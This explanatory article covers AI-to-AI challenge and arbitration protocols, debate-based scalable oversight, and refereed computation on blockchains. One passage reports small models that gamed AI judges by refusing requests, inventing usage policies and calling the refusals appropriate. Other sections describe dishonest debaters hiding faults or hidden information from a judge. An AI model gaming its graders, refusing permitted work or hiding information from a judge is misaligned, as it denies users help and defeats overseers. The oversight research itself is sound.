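# Challenge and arbitration between AI systems, and how to keep the arbiter accountable

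## What is a challenge and arbitration protocol?

A challenge and arbitration protocol is a set of rules for handling disagreements between AI systems. One system gives an answer or takes an action, another disputes it, and a third party, the arbiter, deals with the dispute. The arbiter may be a person, a computer program or another AI system. Some arbiters only point out where the two sides differ, while others decide who is right. Researchers study these protocols mainly as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Software companies have begun adding simple versions to their products.

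A contract dispute shows how the parts fit together. In 2002 the Canadian cable company Rogers signed an agreement to use utility poles managed by the telephone company Aliant. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC (2006), reproduced section 8.1 of the agreement in Telecom Decision 2006-45. The section set a term of five years, renewable for further five-year terms, followed by a comma and the words "unless and until terminated by one year prior notice in writing by either party". Suppose that each company gives the clause to an AI system and asks whether the agreement can end early. One system answers that either side may leave at any time on a year's notice, and the other that a side may leave only when a five-year term ends.

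AI systems could plausibly divide in this way. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give unstable legal interpretations. It also cites work in which GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, stayed fairly consistent when researchers varied the prompt.

### The parts of a protocol

The claim is the answer in dispute. Here, the first system claims that either side may leave at any time, so it is the claimant and the second system is the challenger. The challenger has to say where the claim goes wrong, because a bare "no" would give an arbiter nothing to examine. It could use the argument Rogers made to the regulator, that the words about five-year terms would have no effect if either side could leave whenever it liked. The claimant could respond with Aliant's argument that the comma before "unless" makes the last phrase apply to everything before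 it, and that drafters who wanted to restrict notice to the end of a term would have specified a date.

These arguments and the evidence go into the record, and the arbiter must base its decision, called the ruling, on that record. An appeal is a request for a second look at the ruling. The two systems act on behalf of people or organisations called their principals. Here the principals are Rogers and Aliant, and they bear the cost of a wrong answer about the comma, which the trade outlet Cartt.ca called a "$700,000 piece of punctuation".

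The real case involved no AI, but it went through all these stages. In 2006 the CRTC found the clause "clear and unambiguous" and adopted Aliant's reading. Rogers applied for a review and submitted the French version of the standard agreement, which the CRTC had approved in 2000. The French text allows notice only "un an avant l'expiration du contrat", a year before the contract expires. Aliant objected that the CRTC could not consider outside evidence about a clause it had found unambiguous. If the CRTC had accepted that argument, its first ruling would have kept out the evidence that the ruling was wrong. In Telecom Decision 2007-75, the CRTC (2007) admitted the French text, treated the two versions as equally authoritative and reversed its ruling. It attributed its error to "an incomplete record".

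AI systems depend on the record in much the same way. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers hid one clause of each contract, described a dispute in neutral terms and asked language models who should win. Accuracy reached 82% when the models also had the rest of the contract. Without it, the models seemed to fall back on what such contracts usually provide, and on one artist's unusual contract they did barely better than chance.

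Protocols differ in who may bring a challenge and who decides it. *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a system in which one company's AI audits scientific work by another company's AI. The AI that did the work may dispute a finding only on grounds supplied by its principal. The finding then goes back once to the same auditor, which either withdraws it and logs the reason or upholds it. If the auditor upholds the finding, the dispute can escalate once the rounds run out. Allowing only one return to the auditor prevents endless argument, but the first review still comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

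*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together. When the agents' vote on a piece of content produces no clear result, an arbiter examines whether the deliberation was fair and whether anyone manipulated it, but does not rule on the quality of the content. If someone contests the arbiter's decision, the protocol freezes the content and passes the matter to a human administrator. Other protocols allow no further appeal after some point, so their last ruling is final even if it is wrong.

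### Four kinds of arbiter

The word "arbiter" covers third parties with very different powers. The weakest is a comparer, which only reports where two outputs differ. In the contract dispute, it would report that both outputs identify a five-year term and a one-year notice period but differ on whether notice can end the agreement mid-term. Rogers and Aliant would then have to resolve that difference themselves.

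A mediator goes further and helps the parties resolve the disagreement, but does not rule on it. It could ask each system which premise its answer depends on. Both answers depend on what the phrase after the comma applies to. This is the crux, the point on which the whole disagreement rests. The mediator could then suggest that both systems look for another version of the agreement. If they still disagreed after reading it, the mediator could not choose between them.

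A referee has the power to decide, but only on one narrow point and by a fixed rule. For example, Aliant's letter to Rogers was dated 31 January 2005 and gave 1 February 2006 as the end of the agreement. A referee can establish from a calendar that this was at least a year's notice, and anyone can repeat the check, but a referee can't determine from a calendar what the clause means. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a more abstract referee. Several AI agents propose interpretations and attack one another's proposals, and the arbiter applies a fixed logical rule to the map of attacks to determine which proposals survive. The arbiter doesn't reason about the content of the attacks, so the result is repeatable, but a bad attack can still distort it.

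The most powerful kind is a judge, which weighs the arguments and rules on the merits, as the CRTC did. An AI judge is a language model in this role, often called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the technical literature. For section 8.1, an AI judge would compare the argument about the comma with the argument about the five-year term, choose a reading and give reasons. A second judge could weigh the same arguments and reach the opposite conclusion.

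Some systems combine these powers. In *EIO-Agents* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, code settles whatever it can, such as arithmetic or whether a receipt exists. A language model may decide only what the code leaves open, and it must abstain when the evidence does not favor one answer over the others. The framework never counts a claim as proven on a model's decision alone.

A system's name is a poor guide to its powers. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes a feature called Council, in which an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report on the same question. A "judge model" then summarises where the reports agree and diverge. According to Microsoft's help page, users keep both reports and choose between them or combine them, so the judge model is a comparer in the terms above.

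### Training, checking and trade

Developers use arbiters in three settings, and the oldest is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can grade some tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code. For research reports, which have no single correct answer, it used an AI judge with a written list of criteria.

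*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods as predominant for training models when nobody can check the output directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores outputs by people's preferences, usually using a second model trained to predict them. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Neither method ordinarily includes a challenger, so the judge grades an answer nobody has challenged. Researchers who work on debate want to add a challenge before the verdict becomes a reward.

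That work belongs to scalable oversight, a family of methods by which people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The term's meaning has shifted to cover possible limits in human skill as well as limited human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about using a limited amount of human oversight effectively, and a 2022 definition about systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim as reducing the supervision of hard problems to the supervision of problems people can handle.

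*Comprehension Audits* also notes that no leading AI company has been documented using such protocols in production. But less formal supervision of AI by AI is already common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that their staff may struggle to verify this oversight.

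The second setting is deployment, where arbiters check answers before a user relies on them. Microsoft's Council is one example. Microsoft announced it alongside Critique, in which one model drafts a research report and a second model reviews and improves it. Critique contains a challenge but no separate ruling, because the reviewer's version replaces the draft. Microsoft reported that Critique raised factual accuracy by 2.58 points on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. GPT-5.2, another AI judge, graded that test using written criteria.

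The newest setting is trade between AI agents that buy and sell for their principals. Payment companies have so far concentrated on proving what a user authorised, as CryptoSlate reported of tools from Google and Mastercard, but this does not show whether the goods or work were satisfactory. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a procedure for the disputes that remain. An agent that notices a problem may raise a flag, but only its principal can file a dispute and pay the fee. Both sides then add evidence to a record in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. Code settles questions such as whether a signature is valid, and arbitrators decide those such as whether the work was good enough. The arbitrators are panels of AI systems for transactions up to $1,000 and people for larger ones. Either side may appeal once, to a larger panel whose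 decision is final.

Stone gives an invented example of a dispute over a $250 hotel booking. The principal asks for a room in Portland without naming the state, and the agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The order contains no criteria that software could check, so the dispute goes to an AI panel, which returns $175 to the buyer and leaves $75 with the seller. Software could establish which hotel the agent booked, but nothing in the record determines the 70/30 split, which is the panel's own view of what is fair. The protocol is a draft by one developer at SwarmSync.AI, who calls for a 90-day pilot before general release. The *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), an earlier draft by another developer, addresses similar issues and includes expert determination as one way to reach a decision.

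### Debate and group discussion

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In debate before a judge, the participants argue to a third party that decides which claim is correct. In group discussion, which many papers call multi-agent debate, several models read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes this distinction to classify its own work as debate before a judge.

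Before a judge, the system that reads the contract clause as Rogers did can hold its position to the end, however many other systems disagree, and the judge has to address its argument. In a group discussion, it may give way to the others, and if it does not, they can outvote it.

A vote works badly when most of the voters make the same mistake. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026), three models each classified 580 pairs of an insurance contract and an event as covered, denied or not applicable. They gave three different answers for only 6 pairs, but they repeatedly answered "denied" where the benchmark's annotators had found no relevant clause in the contract.

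### Why an arbiter's mistakes are hard to see

People need a judge mostly when the truth is hard to check, which also makes it hard to tell whether the judge was right. The CRTC's 2006 decision set out both sides' arguments and gave reasons for its conclusion, but a reader with only the English text would have had no firm basis for calling it wrong. The mistake was discovered because a second text existed, Rogers had a reason to produce it, and the regulator was willing to reopen the case.

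AI judges raise the same problem, often without a second text. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an AI judge trained for open-ended tasks, because automatic checks work only on tasks with a checkable answer. The paper compares the judge's verdicts with labels generated by other models, and reports that the judge has not been validated against human preferences in Indian languages. If the judge and those models make the same mistake, the comparison will count it as agreement.

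Liu and colleagues saw models exploit this weakness. They trained small models against AI judges and used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. Some of the small models learned to earn very high scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note that the refusal was appropriate. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, rated these responses highly. On that benchmark, one small model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The training looked successful from the scores alone, and the researchers discovered the trick when they examined the outputs.

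## How does debate before a judge work?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate before a judge as a training method for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. The simplest version has two debaters and five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
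4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side gains exactly what the other loses, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

The judge in the proposal is a person who follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The rules don't assign sides, so neither debater has to defend a falsehood. A debater may also argue that the question is too hard to settle, and should win if that argument holds up. After training, developers can skip the argument and use the answers from the second step.

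Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate should not stop just because the judge feels sure, since the judge may have felt sure of Bali after the first two answers, having forgotten about the passport.

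All the possible points and replies form a large tree, and the debate follows a single path through it, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali had already beaten her first answer. A single path is good evidence only when both debaters choose their best statement every time. For example, if Bob is a strong debater and has no reply about the passport, there probably isn't one.

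Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep its story consistent with the surrounding facts, while its opponent can win by exposing one fault. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test in each setting, and they ran a small test with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game. The debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, as they could about any statement in a debate held in words.

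### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, to work out which questions debate could settle in principle. H runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. For a question of length 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

Without any debate, H can answer only the questions it can solve itself. If Alice may make one statement, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply, Alice wins on question q when

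∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, she has some statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "some statement" or "whatever reply" to this condition. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

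Suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 170, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. If Alice gives the true count at the start, Bob cannot win.

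The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning each debater always finds the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. It also allows a different judge for each problem, so it doesn't show that any particular person could serve as the judge. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

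Bob wins the argument about primes because he can count the primes in each half himself. But a debater with limited computing power may know that a claim is false without being able to say where it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this had happened in debates between people, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a claimant says that 8,633 is prime, although it is 89 × 97. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that the claim is false. The claimant splits it into three parts: 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 62 and none from 63 to 92. If all three were true, the number would be prime. Only the third is false, but a challenger that has run only the quick test has to guess which one to attack, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

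The claimant then splits 63 to 92 into three ranges of ten, and the challenger has to guess again. If it guesses right, it must name one of the ten numbers for the judge to test. Its overall chance of reaching 89 is 1 in 90. If it names 85, the judge finds that 85 does not divide 8,633 and rules for the claimant.

The challenger could try every possible factor of a number that small. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, which is too large to factor in practice. They doubted that this example would fool a judge for long, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried about the physics questions in their debates, because they found they could build obfuscated arguments for all of those questions and saw no reliable way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

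The recipe starts with an answer that may be false. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with further subclaims. After many rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to support almost anything, without needing to know which are false.

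Suppose the judge sees an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Checking 100 steps at random gives a 10% chance of finding the false step, and a 95% chance would take 950 checks. If the judge accepted long arguments until someone found a fault, many false ones would get through, but rejecting them on suspicion would let a dishonest challenger defeat true ones by insisting that there must be a fault somewhere.

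Barnes and Christiano concluded that the PSPACE result had made them too optimistic. When debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. This excludes much of what experts know. Long experience may give a physicist good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without enabling them to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

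### Writing out every step

One repair is to stop splitting the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the claimant writes out its full reasoning, the challenger points to a faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The honest debater can win even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

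In one example, an AI system drafts a contract. A single comma can matter, as Rogers and Aliant discovered in a contract dispute, so somebody has to check every passage. Under this protocol, the challenger does most of the checking, and a person judges a fixed number of sentences however long the contract is. People take part only during training. Afterwards, users rely on the claimant's answer unless the challenger points out a flaw.

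The protocol works only if the claimant can produce reasoning that careful people could check in full, given enough time. The physicist with a sound intuition may have no such reasoning. Even when it exists, it may be enormous, and the debaters have to go through all of it.

People also disagree, so the 2023 paper includes a version for judgments that vary at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes it in detail. At each step, the claimant estimates the probability that the next bit of the working is 1. The debaters then jointly generate a random number that neither controls, and this number determines the bit. The challenger may stop the debate at any point and object to an estimate. If the estimate concerns a human judgment, the judge collects many independent answers to the same question and compares their average with the estimate. The claimant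 loses if the two differ by at least 1/(4d).

The protocol requires 192d² log 100 answers, where d is about 150K and K measures how far the final result can move when the individual judgments shift. This number is constant in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the argument, but even for K = 1 it is about 20 million, using natural logarithms. Proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary, so a practical version might work with far fewer answers, though without the same guarantee.

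Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, examined how many bits of the debate the judge has to read, a number they call the debate query complexity. In their protocol, the claimant writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, where each gate combines two bits by a simple rule such as "and". The challenger names one gate whose output it says is wrong. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs.

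More generally, for a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. The paper also shows that judges who read only on the order of log n bits can settle essentially everything that debate can settle. However, it assumes all-powerful debaters, and the claimant still has to write out a million values. Checking a sentence in a contract may also require a definition from forty pages earlier, whereas a gate can be checked without context.

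### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but no longer requires the challenger to say where the fault is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the claimant the prover and the challenger the estimator. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the right answer is yes. The prover earns a small initial reward that depends on how well the two agree.
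2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
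5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When they reach a claim small enough to judge directly, human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true and still say that exactly one is false, which is consistent with its view that the whole claim is false. The prover now has to find a part where the estimator is badly wrong. Because it doesn't know which part is false, it will probably choose a true one, where the estimator is off by only 10 points. If the prover hides the fault again in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so it gains very little by hiding the fault.

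The estimator's probabilities can be inaccurate, as long as the prover cannot, on average, tell them from the truth. The paper proves that an estimator can achieve this with computing effort comparable to the prover's, but the bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the prover must split each claim into only a few parts. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct one, because each step needs the true answers. Developers would have to rely on training to find a suitable estimator.

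An estimator could abuse this freedom by slightly doubting many parts of a true argument. The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε.

The paper gives the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority changed. If each study has a chance ε of error, the conclusion therefore has at most a 4ε chance of error, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a ρ of 10, because a single error makes it fail. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrects.

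When stability fails, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but true arguments that depend on every detail, such as many mathematical proofs, can also lose. The paper suggests that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs, and debate the rest.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge may reach the wrong result on a particular one. The estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover.

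### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. The claimant splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those parts, and the claimant loses at once if the sensitivity is above a set limit. Otherwise the challenger picks one part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and the process repeats. At the end a person judges a single question.

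Suppose an AI system claims that most of the published papers on a subject support a statistical assumption. If it says two-thirds of them do, but in fact no more than half do, it must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. A paper drawn at random from those it counted then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the error. If the system says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one wrongly counted paper would overturn the majority. The challenger might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol can reject the argument as too fragile.

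The challenger only has to understand how the argument fits together, not work out which part is false. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. These are advantages over prover-estimator debate, but an honest claimant must still find a stable argument and know the answers to its parts.

Each run needs only one human judgment, but catching a false claim usually takes many runs. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels of splitting, each run is guaranteed at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false claim. At that rate, a 95% chance of catching it at least once would take about 3,070 runs and as many human judgments. Checking everything would still take far more judgments. If each claim had 99 parts, five levels would produce about 9.5 billion final questions.

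Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. In the same example, with every final question different, a protocol that is right 95% of the time needs at least 922 judgments, including the challenger's own predictions of what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human share to one judgment, but the debaters would then have to work through all 9.5 billion questions themselves. To go below the bound, a protocol would have to use human judgment other than as a black box, and Li and colleagues leave open how it might do so.

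### What the theorems assume about the judge

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still form an inaccurate picture of other matters. In the version of doubly-efficient debate for varying judgments, the claimant can shift each estimate slightly without losing. Holland and colleagues show that the claimant can use these shifts to convey information about something outside the question, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an extra check for persistent shifts, which limits this strategy, but the debate can still carry other hidden information.

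The models with human judgment also make a more basic assumption, which is that a person's answer to the final question counts as the truth. The version for varying judgments averages out random disagreement, but if most people make the same mistake, asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Irving and colleagues worried that people might favor arguments that fit what they believe, or that a debate about advanced mathematics might end on a step full of concepts the judge has never met. They suggested using several judges, choosing people who judge well, and training them. The theorems assume that the judge is good enough, so experiments are needed to test whether human or AI judges are.

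Even rare mistakes can matter when a protocol needs many judgments. In the five-level example, an honest claimant should win all 3,070 runs. If the judge gets one question in 1,000 wrong at random, the honest claimant has about a 95% chance of losing at least one run, so a rule that rejects a claim after a single loss would reject nearly all true claims.

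## Can a dispute be narrowed to one step that anyone can check?

A dispute over the output of a computer program can be narrowed to a step as small as one addition, which any computer can check. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) uses this fact to guarantee the correct answer to a client who sends a long computation to several servers and trusts none of them, as long as at least one server is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives the method its usual name and describes a prototype that handled Windows programs on live cloud servers.

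### Halving the disputed stretch

Suppose a program takes 1,048,576 steps and two servers return different results. The client could rerun the whole program, but it hired the servers to avoid that work.

After each step the computer is in some state, which includes everything in its memory. Both servers began in the same state, because the client supplied the program and the input, and they ended in different ones. Somewhere there must be a step that they entered in the same state and left in different states. The client finds it as follows:

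1. It asks each server for its state after step 524,288, the midpoint.
2. If the two states match, it keeps the second half of the computation. If they differ, it keeps the first half.
3. It asks for the midpoint of the half it kept, and repeats.

The first question leaves 524,288 steps in dispute and the second leaves 262,144. After 20 questions one step remains. The client runs that step itself, starting from the state both servers accept, and sees whose result is wrong. A program about a thousand times longer would need only ten more questions.

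A state can take up gigabytes, so the servers send a hash of it, a short string computed from its contents. Finding two states with the same hash is practically impossible, so a server that has sent a hash can't later claim a different state. For the last step, the client needs only the small part of memory that the step uses. The servers compute each hash with a Merkle tree, which hashes the pieces of a state in pairs until a single hash is left. This lets a server prove that a piece belongs to the state without sending the rest.

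One honest server is enough because it reports its true state every time. The disputed stretch always begins at a state that both servers accept, and the honest server accepts only correct states. When the client runs the last step, it therefore gets the honest server's result. One server with the right answer would defeat ninety-nine that agree on a wrong one, even though the ninety-nine would win a vote. But if every server is dishonest, the client accepts a wrong answer from whichever one survives.

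The client, acting as referee, compares fingerprints and runs one step. It doesn't need to judge the result as a whole or know what the program is for. Recursive debate also narrows a claim to one small question, but there the challenger may know that a claim is false without knowing which part to attack. Here the challenger has run the same program and has its own value for every step, so it can always find where the two runs diverge. However, this requires the challenger to do all the work again.

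### Accepting claims unless someone objects

Paying two servers for every job is expensive when most answers are right. Blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, save money by accepting a claim unless someone challenges it within a set time, called the challenge period.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposed a system of this kind called Truebit. One party, the solver, does a computation away from the blockchain and posts only the result. Anyone may dispute it, and both sides put down deposits. The computers that maintain the blockchain act as referee and rerun only the disputed step. To save rounds, the solver can post several fingerprints at once. With 32 per round, 1,048,576 steps take four rounds instead of 20, but the solver has to post 128 fingerprints in total.

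Optimistic rollups apply the same idea to batches of transactions. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) describes a version in which whoever posts a batch puts up a stake, and so does anyone who challenges it. A successful challenger receives half of the poster's stake, and the system destroys the rest. A challenger who is wrong loses its stake. If nobody has found an error after about seven days, the batch becomes final, even if nobody has checked it.

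A week-long challenge period is far longer than the checking takes. Designers choose it to allow for an attacker who can keep other people's messages off the blockchain for up to a week (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024, *Dave*). With a shorter period, the attacker could block an honest challenge until the deadline had passed.

Attackers can also post many false claims under different names. Fighting them one after another may prolong the dispute indefinitely, and fighting them all at once may exhaust the honest party's money or computing power. Larger deposits make the attack more expensive, but they also exclude honest people who can't afford them. Nehab and colleagues cite other people's estimates that in BoLD, an existing protocol, the honest side needs at least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose. The estimate for the protocol used by Optimism, a large rollup, is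 51%. They say that their own design avoids this problem and settles disputes in two to five challenge periods. If the estimates are right, one honest party is enough in BoLD and Optimism's protocol only if it can afford to stay in the dispute.

In the original form of the method, an attacker could also post the correct result and then lose on purpose by defending it badly. Newer protocols prevent this by requiring each claim to include a fingerprint of the entire sequence of states. The referee can then reject any defense that doesn't match the fingerprint, and anyone may defend any claim, so a correct claim no longer depends on the honesty of whoever posted it.

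### When does a challenge pay?

Suppose a successful challenge earns a reward R, a failed one loses a bond B, and the claim is wrong with probability p. Someone who challenges without checking makes a profit on average if

pR > (1 − p)B.

This is the same as p > B/(R + B). With a reward of 50 and a bond of 10, the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. Raising the bond to 50 raises the threshold to 50%. In Landis's version, with equal stakes on both sides, a blind challenge pays only if the claim is wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Bonds therefore discourage groundless challenges. They cost an honest challenger little if the referee always rules correctly, since someone who has checked the claim knows the outcome and will get the bond back. If the referee made mistakes, a challenger who was right could still lose the bond.

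Checking also costs something, so the better a system deters cheating, the less anyone earns by checking for it. This is called the verifier's dilemma. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* compares it to policing: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." Suppose a check costs 1, always reveals whether a claim is wrong, and earns 50 when it is. Checking every claim is then profitable on average only if more than 2% of claims are wrong. If 1% are wrong, checking 100 claims costs 100 and earns 50, so nobody motivated by profit will check, and wrong claims will get through.

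*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states the dilemma as a theorem. In any system where checking has a cost, checkers report only success or failure, and honest work always passes, no payment scheme can make consistent honesty the best choice for claimants and checkers at the same time. If claimants never cheated, a checker could report success without looking, collect the same payment and save the cost of the check.

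In equilibrium, some claimants cheat and some claims are checked. Suppose a claimant who cheats gains 20 if nobody checks and loses a stake of 100 if somebody does. The checker receives half the stake, and a check costs 1. Cheating and honesty pay equally well when people check one claim in six, and checking breaks even when 2% of claims are wrong. About 1.7% of all claims are then wrong and go unchecked. Doubling the stake and the reward lowers this to about 0.9%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

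More checkers don't necessarily help. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculated that failure is least likely with as few checkers as feasible. One likely reason is that each checker in a large group can leave the work to the others.

These models assume that people check only for the reward. Landis points out that some people have other reasons, such as protecting their own transactions if they are frequent users. He also wrote in 2023 that the dilemma was not yet a practical problem, because existing rollups did not let outsiders post batches.

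### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying people to check, but someone could take the money without checking. Paying only for errors found also fails if people expect to find none. Their system, Truebit, therefore ensures there are errors to find. In about one task in a thousand, chosen unpredictably, it requires the solver to publish a wrong answer, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell which tasks contain planted errors, so they have a reason to check them all.

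The jackpot must cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. If a check costs 1 and one task in a thousand contains a planted error, a lone checker needs a jackpot of at least 1,000 to break even. Truebit limits each jackpot to a third of its fund, so the fund must hold at least 3,000. Planting errors more often would allow smaller jackpots, but the average payout per task would have to stay at 1 or more.

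Truebit's customers pay for this through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a $1 computation would carry a tax of $5 to $50. This was a design estimate from 2017, not a measurement, and it includes a margin to make sure that at least one checker turns up for every task.

Jackpots also attract fraud. If the deposit were 10 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and the jackpot were 1,000, a solver could post a wrong answer, challenge it under another name and hope to make a profit of 990 ether. Truebit therefore sets deposits above the expected jackpot, which makes taking part more expensive.

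Somebody also has to make the mistakes deliberately and pay the penalties for them. Landis suggests that if only the organisation behind a rollup did this, checkers might look only at that organisation's batches. As an alternative, he discusses hiding small rewards in honest work, where only a proper check would find them.

Planted errors work best when it is easy to confirm that a checker has found one. Zhao and colleagues note that the system otherwise needs a trusted authority or a vote. They propose paying two checkers according to how their reports compare, but each checker has a reason to be honest only if the other one is. In their worked example, half of the stages contain a planted marker. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops the planted errors and has several chosen solvers each submit an answer, so the work is again done more than once.

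### Checking machine learning

A company that rents computing power to train or run an AI model can't easily tell whether the provider stopped the training early or used a cheaper model. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to this problem. Two or more providers do the same job. If their results differ, the referee first finds the training step (one small adjustment of the model's internal numbers) at which they diverged. It then looks inside that step for the first operator (a basic calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers) whose records differ.

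Sometimes the referee can settle the dispute without calculating anything, for example if one provider used the wrong operator or an input that doesn't match its earlier fingerprints. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs the operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

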